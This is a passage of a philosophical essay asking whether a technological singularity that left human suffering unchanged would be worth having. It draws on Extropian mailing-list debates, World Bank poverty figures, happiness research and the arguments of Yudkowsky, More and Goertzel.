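In February 2002 the Extropians were arguing about why some people are worth billions while others work hard and stay poor. Grigg (2002), in *Why life is unfair for so many*, said that one reason transhumanists want a singularity is to see every human being well cared for. Damien Raphael answered that the left would ask why anyone should wait. He wrote that the singularity "has already happened" compared with most of agricultural history. Most people used to wear themselves out growing food while a small elite took the surplus. By 2002, at most 3 per cent of Americans worked directly in producing food, clothes were cheap, life expectancy was at a record high, and the poor were overweight rather than starving.

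Industrial growth is not a singularity in the sense usually meant in this debate, because it involved no minds greater than ours. Raphael might have disagreed. A 1998 post from the same email address, signed Damien R. Sullivan, argued that companies are already superhuman intelligences, since no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. The post attributed the West's success to literacy, reliable contracts and trust, which let strangers work together on a large scale, and observed that the West "extends only slowly elsewhere". People in a poor country could understand how a modern factory worked and still be unable to run one, because they lacked the courts, banks and schools it depended on.

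Grigg agreed that there had been an "agricultural singularity" but denied that it had made life good for the poor. Grigg said that poor Americans were often overweight because they could afford little besides starch, that many people in rich countries lacked adequate health care, and that the poor of the third world were vastly worse off. Atkins added that housing was not cheap in much of the United States. She was not sure that people could yet look after everyone, and thought that trying to might backfire politically. She thought the economic model had not caught up with the technology, and the surplus was still too small to convince people to stop acting as if there were not enough to go round.

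The figures for extreme poverty, which the World Bank now defines as living on less than $3 a day, support both sides of this exchange. The World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* (2026) reports that the share of the world's population in extreme poverty fell from about 60 per cent in 1950 to 10 per cent in 2025. The world's population grew from about 2.5 billion to 8.2 billion over the same period, so the number of people above the line rose from roughly one billion to more than seven billion. These figures are strong evidence against the claim that growth leaves suffering unchanged.

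The fall in extreme poverty has now stopped. World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people were in extreme poverty in 2024. *Banco Mundial* (2026), a summary of the Bank's latest annual report by the Peruvian news site Crónica Viva, gives 811 million and reports that the rate has not changed since 2019. If extreme poverty had kept falling as fast as it did from 2000 to 2013, another 243 million people would have escaped it. Poverty at the higher lines of $4.20 and $8.30 a day kept falling at its earlier pace, so growth was still reaching people who were somewhat less poor.

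Where people live explains much of this. Our World in Data reports that 43 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa are extremely poor this year, against fewer than 2 per cent in South Asia, though more than 80 per cent of South Asians live on between $3 and $10 a day. Over half of the world's extremely poor live in nine economies, and population grows fastest where poverty is highest. If economies keep growing as they did from 2015 to 2024, both the number of extremely poor people and their share of the world's population will be higher in 2030 than now. Suffering counts as "unchanged" if it is the same as it would have been without a singularity, so a singularity would not have to help these people very much to improve on that forecast.

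The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* (2026) reports that consumption worldwide has risen by 70 per cent since 1990, while people in extreme poverty have seen little improvement. Part of this difference comes from the Bank's definition of extreme poverty, since anyone who gets past $3 a day is no longer counted, but that doesn't make the people still in the group any less poor.

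Giving $3 a day to all 824 million people in extreme poverty would lift them over the poverty line even if they had no other income, and would cost about $900 billion a year. A 3 per cent return on $30 trillion would pay for this indefinitely, and $30 trillion is only 0.003 per cent of Yudkowsky's quintillion. The owners of a superintelligence could therefore end extreme poverty and still keep 99.99 per cent of what it made. The best reason to think he was right is that this would take so little generosity.

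But $900 billion is less than 1 per cent of what the world produces in a year. Closing the gap would cost even less than that, because nearly everyone in poverty already has some income and prices in poor countries are low. The world could already afford to do this but has not. Some of the reasons, such as war and governments that steal, would make it hard to help even with unlimited money. Others come from how people with money choose to spend it, and a thousandfold increase in wealth would not necessarily change those choices.

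Health has improved in places where incomes have not. The United Nations estimates that nearly 13 million children died before their fifth birthday in 1990 and 4.8 million in 2023, while the death rate fell from over 90 per thousand births to 37. The rate in sub-Saharan Africa is about 70. About 150 of every thousand babies died in their first year alone in England and Wales in 1900, then among the richest places on earth. African children today are much safer than those babies were, largely because vaccines, clean water and treatment for diarrhoea are cheap once someone has worked out how to provide them, so a discovery made in a rich country can save children whose parents remain poor.

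Malaria is a less encouraging case. Deaths fell by about a third between 2000 and 2019, mainly because of insecticide-treated nets and better drugs, but then rose. The World Health Organization's *World malaria report 2025* estimates that there were 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024. Most of the dead were African children under five. The parasite has been evolving resistance to the drugs, and mosquitoes to the insecticides, so greater intelligence could help by designing new drugs and insecticides. But many of these children had infections that existing drugs can cure, and died because they did not get the drugs in time.

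### Whether richer people are happier

If growth did reach everyone, they might still feel no better, as Pearce's argument about biology suggests. *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (Easterlin, 1974) described what became known as the Easterlin paradox, which economists have argued about ever since. At any one time, richer people in a country report being happier than poorer people, yet average happiness does not seem to rise as the whole country grows richer. Americans became much better off between 1946 and 1970, but surveys found no lasting increase in how happy they said they were.

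Easterlin's explanation was that people judge their lives by comparing themselves with others. Someone who gets a bigger house feels better off if her neighbours still have small ones, but not if they all get bigger houses too. On this account, how a singularity's wealth is divided matters a good deal. If everyone's holdings grow a thousandfold, nobody's relative position changes and happiness should stay about the same. If everyone gets an equal share of that wealth, people at the bottom catch up with those above them and should feel better, though some of the rich may feel worse.

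Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, disputed the paradox itself. Using data from many more countries, they found that people in richer countries are clearly more satisfied with their lives and that satisfaction tends to rise as a country's economy grows. They found no income level beyond which satisfaction stops rising. Easterlin and colleagues (2010) replied in *The happiness–income paradox revisited* that this confuses short-term and long-term changes. Happiness falls in recessions and rises in recoveries, but over ten years or more they found no link between how fast a country's economy grew and whether its people became happier.

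Both sides accept that the same sum of money matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Satisfaction rises by about the same amount each time income doubles. Angus Deaton (2008), in *Income, Health, and Well-Being around the World*, compared 123 countries, and his results imply that each doubling goes with a little over half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, which at that rate would add nearly six points. That would take someone who rates her life at 4, as many people in the poorest countries do, almost to the top of the scale, but it would take someone who starts at 7 past 10, so the pattern probably cannot hold that far. No country has ever been far enough ahead of the others to show what ten doublings would do. Income per person in the United States is perhaps forty or fifty times that of sub-Saharan Africa, which is between five and six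 doublings.

These studies measure satisfaction or happiness, not suffering. Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers (2023) came closer to measuring suffering in *Income and emotional well-being*, which they wrote to settle a disagreement about earlier results. They found that most of the more than 33,000 working Americans they studied were happier the more they earned, with no sign of levelling off. Among the unhappiest fifth or so, happiness rose with income only up to about $100,000 a year. They suggested that money relieves some kinds of misery, but that more of it does not relieve what remains, such as heartbreak, bereavement or depression.

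That would leave some suffering in place after a singularity that brought only wealth, but far less than there is today, because almost everyone in the world earns much less than $100,000.

### What AI had changed by late 2026

AI can now do some intellectual work that no human had managed, so we can look for early signs of how far such ability helps ordinary people. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

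The best evidence about people's health comes from a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening that began enrolling women in 2021. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with support from AI, and then followed them for two years to see who developed cancer between screenings. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* that screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and gave no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which tend to be more dangerous, were 12 per cent less common with AI, at 1.55 per thousand women instead of 1.76. That difference amounts to about eleven women in a group of 53,000, and it could have been due to chance.

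This is real relief, though as an intellectual achievement it is small next to the Navier–Stokes proof. Getting from the first scan to the published result took nearly five years, because tumours take time to grow however fast computers are. The trial did not measure deaths, which would take longer still. It also took place in a country that already invites every middle-aged woman to be screened, and a better way of reading scans doesn't help where there are no scanners. In earlier results from the same trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. That could matter more to poor countries, because a hospital with only one radiologist could examine many more women.

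Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a general explanation for this kind of gap. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast it affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the ability of the machines. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks whose results are easy to check and how well it does on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but finding out whether a new way of paying nurses in Malawi saves children takes years of fieldwork, and people may still disagree about the answer.

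Yudkowsky would have replied that although all past growth and the mammography trial went through human institutions, a superintelligence might not have to. It could make medicines, deliver them and persuade people to take them without waiting for a ministry of health. Kapoor and his colleagues do not assume that AI research ends in superintelligence, so their argument doesn't rule this out. The poverty figures don't either, since most were collected before AI could do much of this work. The record does show that knowledge and wealth by themselves leave many people behind. A superintelligence that could bypass our institutions would also have to want to, which brings back the assumption that it is egalitarian.

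Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. He is less sure about poverty because, he argues, economies are full of human constraints such as corruption, whereas new technology depends largely on intelligence. His "dream scenario" is for poor countries to grow by 20 per cent a year. At that rate, an income of $2,000 a year, about the average he gives for sub-Saharan Africa, would pass $12,000 in ten years, roughly where China is now. He does not expect this to happen by default, and says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for everyone else.

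He is most hopeful about health, because programmes such as smallpox eradication have worked even in very poor countries. He thinks a reasonable goal is for the developing world to be healthier within five to ten years of powerful AI than rich countries are today, even if rich countries are healthier still by then. That would reduce suffering enormously but still leave a large gap between rich and poor.

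In his later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei worries more about who gets the money. He thinks very fast growth could do harm as well as good, since AI could take over much of the work that people now do while a few owners collect most of the gains. He proposes taxation to deal with this and urges the rich to give more away. He cites the Gates Foundation and the American AIDS programme PEPFAR, both of which depended on somebody deciding to pay for them, as proof that aid can save millions of lives in poor countries.

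A singularity that relieved nobody therefore seems unlikely, unless the new minds ignored us or their owners shared nothing. One that helped most people and missed some is much easier to imagine. The World Bank expects that by 2030, 87 per cent of the extremely poor will live in sub-Saharan Africa, in places affected by conflict or weak government, or in both. Anything that depends on roads, clinics and honest officials will reach them last. If cancer were curable in Stockholm but the clinic nearest a village in South Sudan still had no malaria drugs, total suffering would have fallen, but the singularity would have changed nothing for a mother in that village.

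## The case that only relief makes it worthwhile

On the relief view, a singularity that helped only some people could still be worth having, but one that relieved nobody could not. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Intelligence and technology are only means to other things.
2. Something that is only a means is worth no more than what it brings about.
3. What makes an outcome good is how well lives go in it.
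4. So a singularity that improves no lives has no value, and its costs make it worse than nothing.

On this argument, greater intelligence (K) and the succession (T) are both zero in the sum V = R + G + N + K + T − C, because they count only through their effects on somebody's life. If nobody's life improves, relief (R), other human goods (G) and the welfare of the new minds (N) also add nothing, which leaves only the cost (C).

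This conclusion is weaker than the relief view. It implies that a singularity must improve lives to be worthwhile, but a life can improve without any relief from suffering, as when a healthy and contented child learns to play the piano. The relief view needs a further premise, either that only relief counts as an improvement or that relief has to come first. Pearce, who thinks that minimising suffering matters above all, would add such a premise, but Yudkowsky and More would not.

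### Technology as an instrument

More accepted the first step for technology. In his 1998 Principles he favoured technology for the good it can do, and he kept the point in his revision, *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003). He was less clear about intelligence. Both versions list greater intelligence first among the things to seek. In 1998 he also called law and government means to "happiness and progress", which makes progress a goal alongside happiness.

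More may have thought that intelligence is part of a good life, so that a woman who gains understanding lives better even if her back hurts as much as before. Or he may have thought that intelligence is worth having whether or not it improves anyone's life. The first reading is better supported by the 2003 text, where he explains "extropy" as a metaphor for everything that contributes to human flourishing. On that reading, he agrees that only lives matter but denies that intelligence is only a means. He could then see value in a singularity that made people wiser and left them just as ill, though it is harder to see what he would value in one that produced brilliant machines with no effect on anybody.

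Pope Leo XIV, who is not a transhumanist, takes a similar view of technology in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) on artificial intelligence. According to the Vatican's summary, he thinks humanity must choose whether to build its civilisation on technology and progress alone or to put the dignity of the person at the centre and treat technical progress as a tool. He illustrates the choice with the biblical stories of the Tower of Babel and the rebuilding of Jerusalem.

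Dignity is a slightly different standard from welfare. Suppose superintelligences kept people healthy and amused, as a kind owner keeps a dog, and let them decide nothing. That might count as a success if only people's feelings matter, but concern for dignity gives a reason to object. A singularity that left people hungry while its owners prospered would fail by either standard.

### Relief as a motive

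Yudkowsky said that the wish to end suffering first drew him to the singularity. Under the principle of Apotheosis, he wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that most of the others live in quiet desperation. He was working to stop all such evils permanently, including child abuse, poverty, torture, tyranny and old age. He said he could never promise success, but because he was working on it, he felt he could look any abused child or starving beggar in the eye without the usual guilt of living comfortably in the West.

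The figure is about 55 million deaths a year. It includes people who die in their nineties, which makes sense for someone who counts old age as an evil. A reader who objects only to early deaths would count fewer.

If relief had been Yudkowsky's only reason, a singularity that left suffering unchanged would have been a complete failure for him. It would also have ended his freedom from guilt, which depended on the work having some chance of helping the beggar. But Apotheosis was supposed to bring people endless growth as well as an end to pain, and he dismissed a future of mere physical pleasure as sterile.

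Yudkowsky also did not put human welfare above everything else. He refused to hope for an Apotheosis that went against "the ultimate good", if there is such a thing, and accepted that superintelligences that saw no reason to keep humans might be right. He would simply choose Apotheosis only if morality had no objective basis. So he saw relief as a powerful reason to want a singularity, but did not make it a condition.

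Samantha Atkins was more concerned with what would happen to people before the singularity. In April 2001, during a dispute over whether to spend money on food for the poor or on the singularity, she asked for a fuller account of how the steps towards it would affect people's "lives and living conditions". She was not satisfied with everyone else muddling along while a few of the best and brightest created a miracle. She wanted to know what supporters would do about poverty in the meantime, and about technology that made skills obsolete faster than people could learn new ones.

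Part of her answer was that supporters could publicize how AI and nanotechnology might solve problems people have now. She also thought that the world people made on the way to the singularity would shape it and might decide whether it happened at all. If so, even someone who cares only about greater intelligence has a reason to relieve suffering early, since workers who lose their livelihoods may vote to stop the research. That reason would disappear if the research could succeed without the workers' consent, but someone who holds the relief view would still want to help them.

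### Goertzel's complaint

Goertzel (2000), a sympathiser, made the fullest criticism of the movement on this point in *The Extropian Creed*. He shared most of the Extropians' optimism about technology. He wanted people to be free to take drugs that sharpen the mind and to alter their own bodies, and he admired the Extropians for seeing that humans need not be the final stage of evolution. But he objected to what they said, or failed to say, about everyone else.

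More had written that the ideal Extropian would resemble Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, someone who has risen above ordinary human limits and creates his own values, but would not be a plunderer and would "exude benevolence". Goertzel found that reassuring but hard to reconcile with remarks by Moravec, who had told an interviewer that what happened to people hardly mattered in the long run. Goertzel also thought the benevolence was "oddly understated". If Extropians believed that free markets and rapid technical progress would make everyone rich, he expected them to explain how the wealth would reach the poor. They seldom did, and he wondered how seriously they took the idea.

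More's 1998 Principles support this. They predict economic growth and new resources from space, and they express concern for improving society, but they do not explain how someone with no money would get a share. This omission is only weak evidence of indifference, however, because a libertarian who thinks markets obviously help the poor may see no need to say so.

Goertzel's other evidence was his friend Sasha Chislenko, a computer scientist who had died earlier that year. Chislenko equated wealth with value and once argued, half joking, that air should have a price and that people who couldn't pay it should suffocate. Yet he gave his own ideas away online and was always willing to help younger researchers. Goertzel saw this as a conflict between the Extropian creed and the people who held it. He warned against generalising from one man, and the story is better evidence about Chislenko than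 about the movement. It does suggest we should be careful about inferring a person's motives from the philosophy he defends.

Goertzel thought kind people adopted this philosophy because they had noticed how much moral rules vary. Hindus consider it wrong to eat cows, for example, and most Americans do not. If morality seems arbitrary, it is tempting to ignore it and pursue knowledge and power, which seem to mean the same thing everywhere.

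He answered that at least one value is not arbitrary. In the mid-1990s he had suggested on the Extropians' list that compassion is an ethical universal, though cultures and species may express it differently. By compassion he meant feeling what others feel and acting for their good without asking for anything in return. He argued that complex societies could not have developed without it. List members replied with some abuse and a few refutations in the style of Ayn Rand, then went back to their earlier topics.

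The argument supports less than Goertzel wanted. Even if every society needs compassion, it may need it only among its own members, and many societies have treated outsiders cruelly while being kind to their own. Greater minds might likewise be compassionate to one another but indifferent to us. A trait that helped societies develop also isn't necessarily good, since obedience and fear of strangers may have helped too. Goertzel's case works better as an appeal to readers who already care about other people to keep doing so when they think about the far future.

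At the end of the essay he proposed "a humanist transhumanism" as an alternative. People would gain the freedoms that the Extropians wanted, but without "cavalier disregard" for those who could not afford the new devices, or even feed their children properly. He hoped that human compassion would outlast the human body in its present form, and he said that transhumanists should vigorously oppose any alliance between their technology and an uncompassionate politics. He gave no programme for bringing about a humanist transhumanism, and he did not say that a singularity without relief would be worthless.

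### The libertarian reply

Also in September 2000, a list member, Paul Hughes (no relation to James Hughes), announced that he was boycotting the movement. He accepted that free markets would probably make everyone more prosperous, but he objected to what he called a "dominating disdain" for the poor, and to calm, reasonable posts in favour of a system in which only the wealthy could afford basic civil protections. Max More answered that the Extropian Principles did not require anyone to accept a particular economic or political system.

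That was true of the version then in force. In 1998 More had replaced the principle of Spontaneous Order, which praised the free market at length, with one called Open Society, which ruled out theocracies and authoritarian or totalitarian states but allowed many other arrangements. Members' views had changed less. Hal Finney still thought libertarianism was the natural politics for an Extropian, because it puts the fewest limits on what people do. In a passage Hanson quoted, Finney asked what a minimum wage could mean among minds of every level, and how social equality could survive when some beings think millions of times faster than others. He concluded that leaving people alone would work best. But someone who thinks a million times more slowly than her competitors might earn little in a free market.

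Michael Lorrey, whose earlier remark had started the quarrel with Paul Hughes, said that he also cared about the poor and had been poor himself. He had grown up among very poor families in New Hampshire. Lorrey wrote that he left the Air Force during the recession of 1991, lost a promised job at Boeing to a hiring freeze and ended up homeless in Seattle. Six months later he had three jobs and was back in school, without any government help. He believed that uniform government schemes fail because people are poor for many reasons, and that education does more good, but only for people who make an effort. His experience is evidence of what a healthy, trained adult can do in a rich country, but it has little bearing on the situation of a four-year-old with malaria.

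A list member called Lee made the libertarian case by asking whether a hungry, homeless man would gain more from empathy or from food and shelter, and which economic system produces the most food and shelter for the most people. The Australian writer Damien Broderick replied that Lee should compare the numbers of visibly hungry and homeless people in the United States and Australia. Neither man gave figures, and Broderick's reply shifted the question somewhat, from how much an economy produces to who goes without.

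Despite their disagreements, Lee, Lorrey and Broderick all judged an economic system by what it does for people in need. Goertzel had asked for such a standard in 1996, when another list member claimed that an order which emerges from repeated competition is likely to be good. Goertzel objected that this would make any stable social pattern good by definition, including serfdom, which lasted for centuries. Defending the claim would require first defining "good" and then showing that competition tends to produce it.

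Once both sides agree to judge by how people fare, much of their disagreement is about evidence. The fall in extreme poverty since 1950 supports the libertarians more than Goertzel acknowledged, although governments paid for much of the schooling and vaccination that accompanied it. Paul Hughes reported that several people had said the poor by definition deserve nothing. The evidence would not satisfy anyone who holds that view, because they deny that relieving poor people's suffering is a goal at all.

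Michael Wiik joked in reply to Paul Hughes that the poor would have a great time, because they would inherit a planet full of devices that the singularity's supporters had left behind. His joke resembles the theory that wealth trickles down, and both leave open whether the poor would get what they need, such as malaria drugs.

### Benevolence as a gift or a duty

More's 1998 Principles described benevolence as a disposition to be helpful, with no obligation to sacrifice one's own interests. In *The Overhuman in the Transhuman*, More (2010) contrasts two transhumanists who both want to raise up everyone else. The utilitarian, who thinks people should do whatever produces the most good overall, regards this as an obligation, while the follower of Nietzsche does it out of an overflow of strength, health or well-being.

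More believed that both were consistent with transhumanism and that neither was the only true kind. He did not want to rule out the version held by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had stressed concern for the welfare of all humans and other sentient beings and had placed transhumanism closer to the utilitarian John Stuart Mill than to Nietzsche. More also pointed out that even someone who accepts no duty to others has practical reasons to help them if one person's gain need not be another's loss.

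The difference matters if suffering stays the same. On the utilitarian view, someone who could have relieved suffering and did not has done wrong. On the Nietzschean version, a superhuman who keeps everything for himself may be less admirable than one who gives freely, but he has broken no obligation, and his own rise could still be a success. Poor people would be like someone who depends on gifts instead of wages. They might receive more, but they would have no grounds for complaint if they received nothing.

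### Some people or everyone

Even among transhumanists who care about the benefits, there is a question of how many people must get them. Someone might say that a singularity is worth having only if at least somebody benefits, or only if everyone has the chance to. The two conditions give different results:

| Outcome | Does somebody benefit? | Does everyone have the chance? |
|---|---|---|
| One person in a hundred benefits and nobody else can | Yes | No |
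| Everyone benefits except the poorest tenth, who can't get access | Yes | No |
| Everyone has access and half of them decline | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone has access and all of them decline | No | Yes |

Transhumanists commonly hold that everyone should have the opportunity to become posthuman, meaning to gain abilities far beyond those of any present human. They appeal to fairness, solidarity and the relief of suffering, and also to self-interest, since insisting on access for everyone improves their own and their families' chances of getting it. They usually consider wide access necessary for complete success. If only a small elite could become posthuman, the result would, in their view, fall well short of the ideal but still have some value.

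Universal access is too strict a condition for the relief view. If a treatment cured 8.1 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, it would still count as worthless under this condition. The first vaccines and antibiotics would also have failed the test. But requiring only that somebody benefit is too weak, because a benefit to one billionaire would be enough. A better version of the relief view gives more weight to improvements for people who are worse off, so a singularity counts as better the further its benefits reach toward the worst off.

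Some transhumanists also argue that wide access is a reason for haste, since about 55 million more people die without the new technology in every year of delay. This assumes that people get access as soon as the technology is invented. If it could prevent every death but only one person in a hundred could get it at first, having it a year earlier would save about 550,000 people. Saving the other 54 million would require work on access as well as speed.

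### When a means is worth more than its results

People often value a means that never brings anything about. A family may be glad they owned a fire extinguisher for thirty years even if they never had a fire, because they couldn't have known the house would be safe. Similarly, a singularity with a one in ten chance of halving suffering has the same expected value as one certain to reduce it by a twentieth, so it could have been worth attempting even if it turned out to relieve nobody.

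This is compatible with the relief argument, which concerns a singularity that we know leaves suffering unchanged, but it makes such a singularity hard to recognise. New minds that had done nothing for people in their first year might still cure malaria in their second. Someone living at the time could reasonably be glad that the minds existed, for the same reason that the family is glad to have the extinguisher.

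Knowledge and art are harder cases, because people value them both as means and for themselves. A painting may cover a damp patch on the wall, but few owners would swap it for cardboard that covered the patch just as well. A widow may want to know how her husband died, although the answer can't help him and may make her sadder. The rule that a means is worth no more than its results applies only to things that are only means. If intelligence, like the painting, is also valued for itself, the argument fails at its first step.

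A defender can reply that both examples involve somebody's life. The owner enjoys looking at the picture, and the widow is better off without a false belief, even if she is no happier. The defender can then still claim that only lives matter, but must accept that knowledge can make a life better without relieving any pain.

### Whose lives count

The third step of the argument is not limited to human lives. If a singularity left eight billion people as they are and created eight billion conscious, happy artificial minds, many more lives would be going well. Someone who thinks that all that matters is how lives go would have a reason to want this singularity, even though no human would suffer any less.

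A supporter of the relief view could plausibly reply that the happiness of the new minds does nothing for the people who are still suffering. Parents whose daughter is ill don't make her better by having a second, healthy child, however glad they may be to have him. The supporter could also reply that only human lives matter, but that is less plausible and difficult to defend. Malaria is bad for a child mainly because of what she feels and loses, and another kind of mind could feel and lose things too.

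A harsher example supports the same reply. If someone painlessly killed everyone alive and replaced them with an equal number of similar people, total well-being might not change, but those who died would have lost everything. So what happens to particular people matters as well as the total. Someone can still think it good that the new minds exist while thinking that the singularity failed everyone who had been hoping for help.

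### Great joys and no relief

A singularity might give every person an hour of great happiness each day, better than anything people have felt before, but take away no pain. A woman with arthritis who used to have four hours of pain and twelve ordinary hours in a sixteen-hour day would then have eleven ordinary hours, one wonderful hour, and the same four hours of pain.

This singularity seems worth having, and the woman herself would probably say so, although a strict version of the relief view implies that it is not. People in chronic pain still want to hear music and go to their children's weddings, and they don't think these are pointless just because the pain comes back afterwards. Her life has improved, so if how lives go is all that matters, the four-step argument gives no reason to reject the singularity unless it requires giving up too much.

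The strict view still has something in its favour. We call an ambulance for someone in agony, but not for someone missing out on ecstasy. If the machines' owners could have cured the woman's arthritis but chose to provide the happy hour instead, she would have good reason to complain. If the happy hours went only to people who were already comfortable, many of us would think much less of the achievement. These points support putting relief first when people have to choose between it and other goods, but they don't make the joys worthless when relief is not available.

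### Nothing but theorems

Suppose a singularity's machines settled every mathematical question they could, stored the results and did nothing else. Whether this improved any lives would depend on the details. If people could read the proofs, some mathematicians would be delighted, though others would lose their jobs. If the machines were conscious and enjoyed the work, their enjoyment would count too.

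Suppose that no human can follow or use the proofs, and that the machines feel nothing. Then more truths are on record, but no one's life is any different. If the relief argument is right, this outcome has no value, and it is a net loss once we include the cost of the machines. Anyone who thinks it has some value has to reject either the claim that intelligence is only a means or the claim that only lives matter.

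Many people see something fine in a perfect library of proofs, but some of that feeling may come from imagining a reader who understands them, which the example does not allow. A person who still valued the library without a reader could refuse to give up a single mosquito net for it. She would reject the relief argument's claim that such a singularity has no value, but she would agree that it was not worth having. To disagree about that as well, she would have to think that intelligence matters more than what the same money could do for a sick child.

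## The case that greater intelligence is valuable in itself

Someone who would pay for the machines before paying for the child's treatment could have either of two reasons. She might think that great intelligence is good in itself, as many people think friendship is. Or she might value intelligence only as a means, because she thinks that nobody yet knows what is good in itself and that we should start by building minds that can find out.

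Only the belief that intelligence is good in itself treats it as having final value, which is K in the earlier sum. Yudkowsky defended something close to each position between 1996 and 2000, but he gave a much more detailed argument for the one about finding out what is good.

### The interim meaning of life

At seventeen, Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay *Staring into the Singularity* in *Sites*, a message to the Extropians' list. The essay included an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible, and he spent the next few weeks defending it on the list.

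That December, Yudkowsky explained that most goals are steps towards other goals. A man crosses the room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow his nose, and blows his nose to stop an itch. Yudkowsky thought that such chains end either in something we were brought up to want and have never questioned, or in something evolution made us want, such as relief from itching. Neither origin shows that the thing is worth wanting. He used "the meaning of life" to mean a goal that needs no further goal to justify it. He couldn't find one, so he adopted the interim goal of finding it through the singularity.

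He expected greater minds to do better because he measured smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can understand and what it can invent. He imagined a mind so improved that everything it could once have invented would be obvious to it, and it would take in all human knowledge in a flash, as we take in a picture. Such a mind would automatically question all its goals, so it would look for the meaning of life without being asked.

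The argument has five steps:

1. Either something is worth doing for its own sake or nothing is.
2. If nothing is, our choices make no difference, so we can ignore that possibility when we choose.
3. If something is, we don't know what it is, because our present goals come from evolution and upbringing.
4. A greater mind is more likely than we are to find out, and it would act on what it found.
5. So creating such a mind is the right choice in every case where any choice is right.

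In February 1999, Yudkowsky sent Nick Bostrom a formal version of the second step. He had just said that a superintelligence would find its own goals whatever goals it started with, and Bostrom had answered, "What?!?" Yudkowsky asked him to imagine an AI that starts with no goals at all. Let *p* be the probability that at least one goal has a value other than zero, and let V(A) be what an action A is worth, on average, if so. The expected value of A is then

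EV(A) = p × V(A) + (1 − p) × 0

and A is better than B by p × (V(A) − V(B)). If A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, A wins by 3 points when *p* is 0.5 and by 0.06 when *p* is 0.01. The size of *p* affects the margin but never the winner, as long as *p* is above zero. The AI can therefore act as if something matters without believing that anything does.

This explains why doubts about the meaning of life troubled Yudkowsky so little. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he wrote that his dedication to the singularity stayed about the same whether he gave the bleaker possibilities a probability of 0 or 90 per cent.

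Human suffering has no special place in this argument because our dislike of pain is one of the goals that evolution gave us. In February 1997 Yudkowsky asked why survival should be the meaning of life just because our genes happen to give it a value of +42, and whether death would be the meaning of life if the number were −42. He refused to give "one arbitrary number such power over my life". The same reasoning applies to pain. He allowed that the meaning of life might turn out to be an experience such as pleasure, and thought that everybody's pleasure would then count. The argument therefore leaves the greater mind to decide whether suffering matters.

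Suppose a singularity came and hungry people stayed hungry. The new minds' inaction would be evidence that feeding people was not especially important only if those minds had found out what matters and were acting on it. They might instead never have looked, or not cared, and the hungry could not easily tell which was true.

Other supporters of hastening the singularity did take suffering into account. Tim Freeman, whose correspondence with Yudkowsky appears in Yudkowsky (1996), *Interim purpose*, thought that whatever people suffered before the singularity was small compared with the suffering and lost experience that would follow if it never came. Because he was comparing amounts, his case for the singularity would be much weaker if suffering continued unchanged afterwards.

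Freeman also thought the aim should be to maximise the chance of reaching the singularity, rather than to reach it as soon as possible. Yudkowsky answered that the fastest path was also the most likely to succeed, because he did not think civilisation would last long enough for a slower one. The five steps give no reason to hurry, since if a greater mind can discover what matters, it can do so in 2060 as well as in 2010. The case for haste has to rest on Yudkowsky's forecast of a nanotechnology war or on the number of people who die while waiting.

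### The sovereignty of intelligence

Yudkowsky came closer to valuing intelligence for itself in the principle he called Intelligence. He wrote that, for him, intelligence is the essence of morality because it is the essence of decision and thought. He asked whether a dog could have understood an ape, or a hunter-gatherer could have predicted Socrates, and claimed that anyone who argues about such matters already admits "the sovereignty of intelligence".

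Yudkowsky's argument is roughly that a philosopher who says the most intelligent minds should not have the last word on what to do is herself relying on greater intelligence to correct lesser intelligence. A Neanderthal could never have thought of her argument, so if she is right, everyone who lacked the intelligence to think of it was missing something important. Yudkowsky believed that he would have got everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years, and that at least one equally deep argument was still unknown to him. He called this his ultimate reason for being a Singularitarian.

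Yudkowsky's reasoning is about who can best judge what matters. It is a good reason to listen to better thinkers and to hold our own conclusions loosely, but it does not show that intelligence is valuable in itself. A doctor knows better than her patients what will make them healthy, but they value her knowledge because they want to be healthy. The best judge of what matters might also decide that kindness matters more than good judgment.

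His appeal to history may also help the relief view. Over the past few centuries people have changed their minds about slavery, beating children and the treatment of animals, and the new arguments mostly persuaded them to count suffering they had ignored. If greater minds continued in that direction, they would care about suffering more than we do. This isn't guaranteed, since everyone who changed their mind was human and could feel pain.

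Someone who thinks intelligence is valuable in itself has to rely mainly on examples, such as a universe where unfeeling machines prove theorems nobody can use. If that universe seems better than one containing only rock, intelligence may be worth something even when it benefits nobody.

Some examples count against the view that intelligence is valuable in itself. A torturer's brilliance doesn't seem to be a redeeming feature, and it usually makes him worse. A defender of the view can reply that his intelligence is good but the harm he does with it outweighs the good. Immanuel Kant gave a different account in 1785, writing that intelligence and other talents can be extremely bad in someone with a bad will. On his account, the value of intelligence depends on what its owner wants to do with it. If the minds in a singularity could easily have cured malaria but didn't care to, their intelligence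 would then have little or no value.

### Paul Hughes and the Borg

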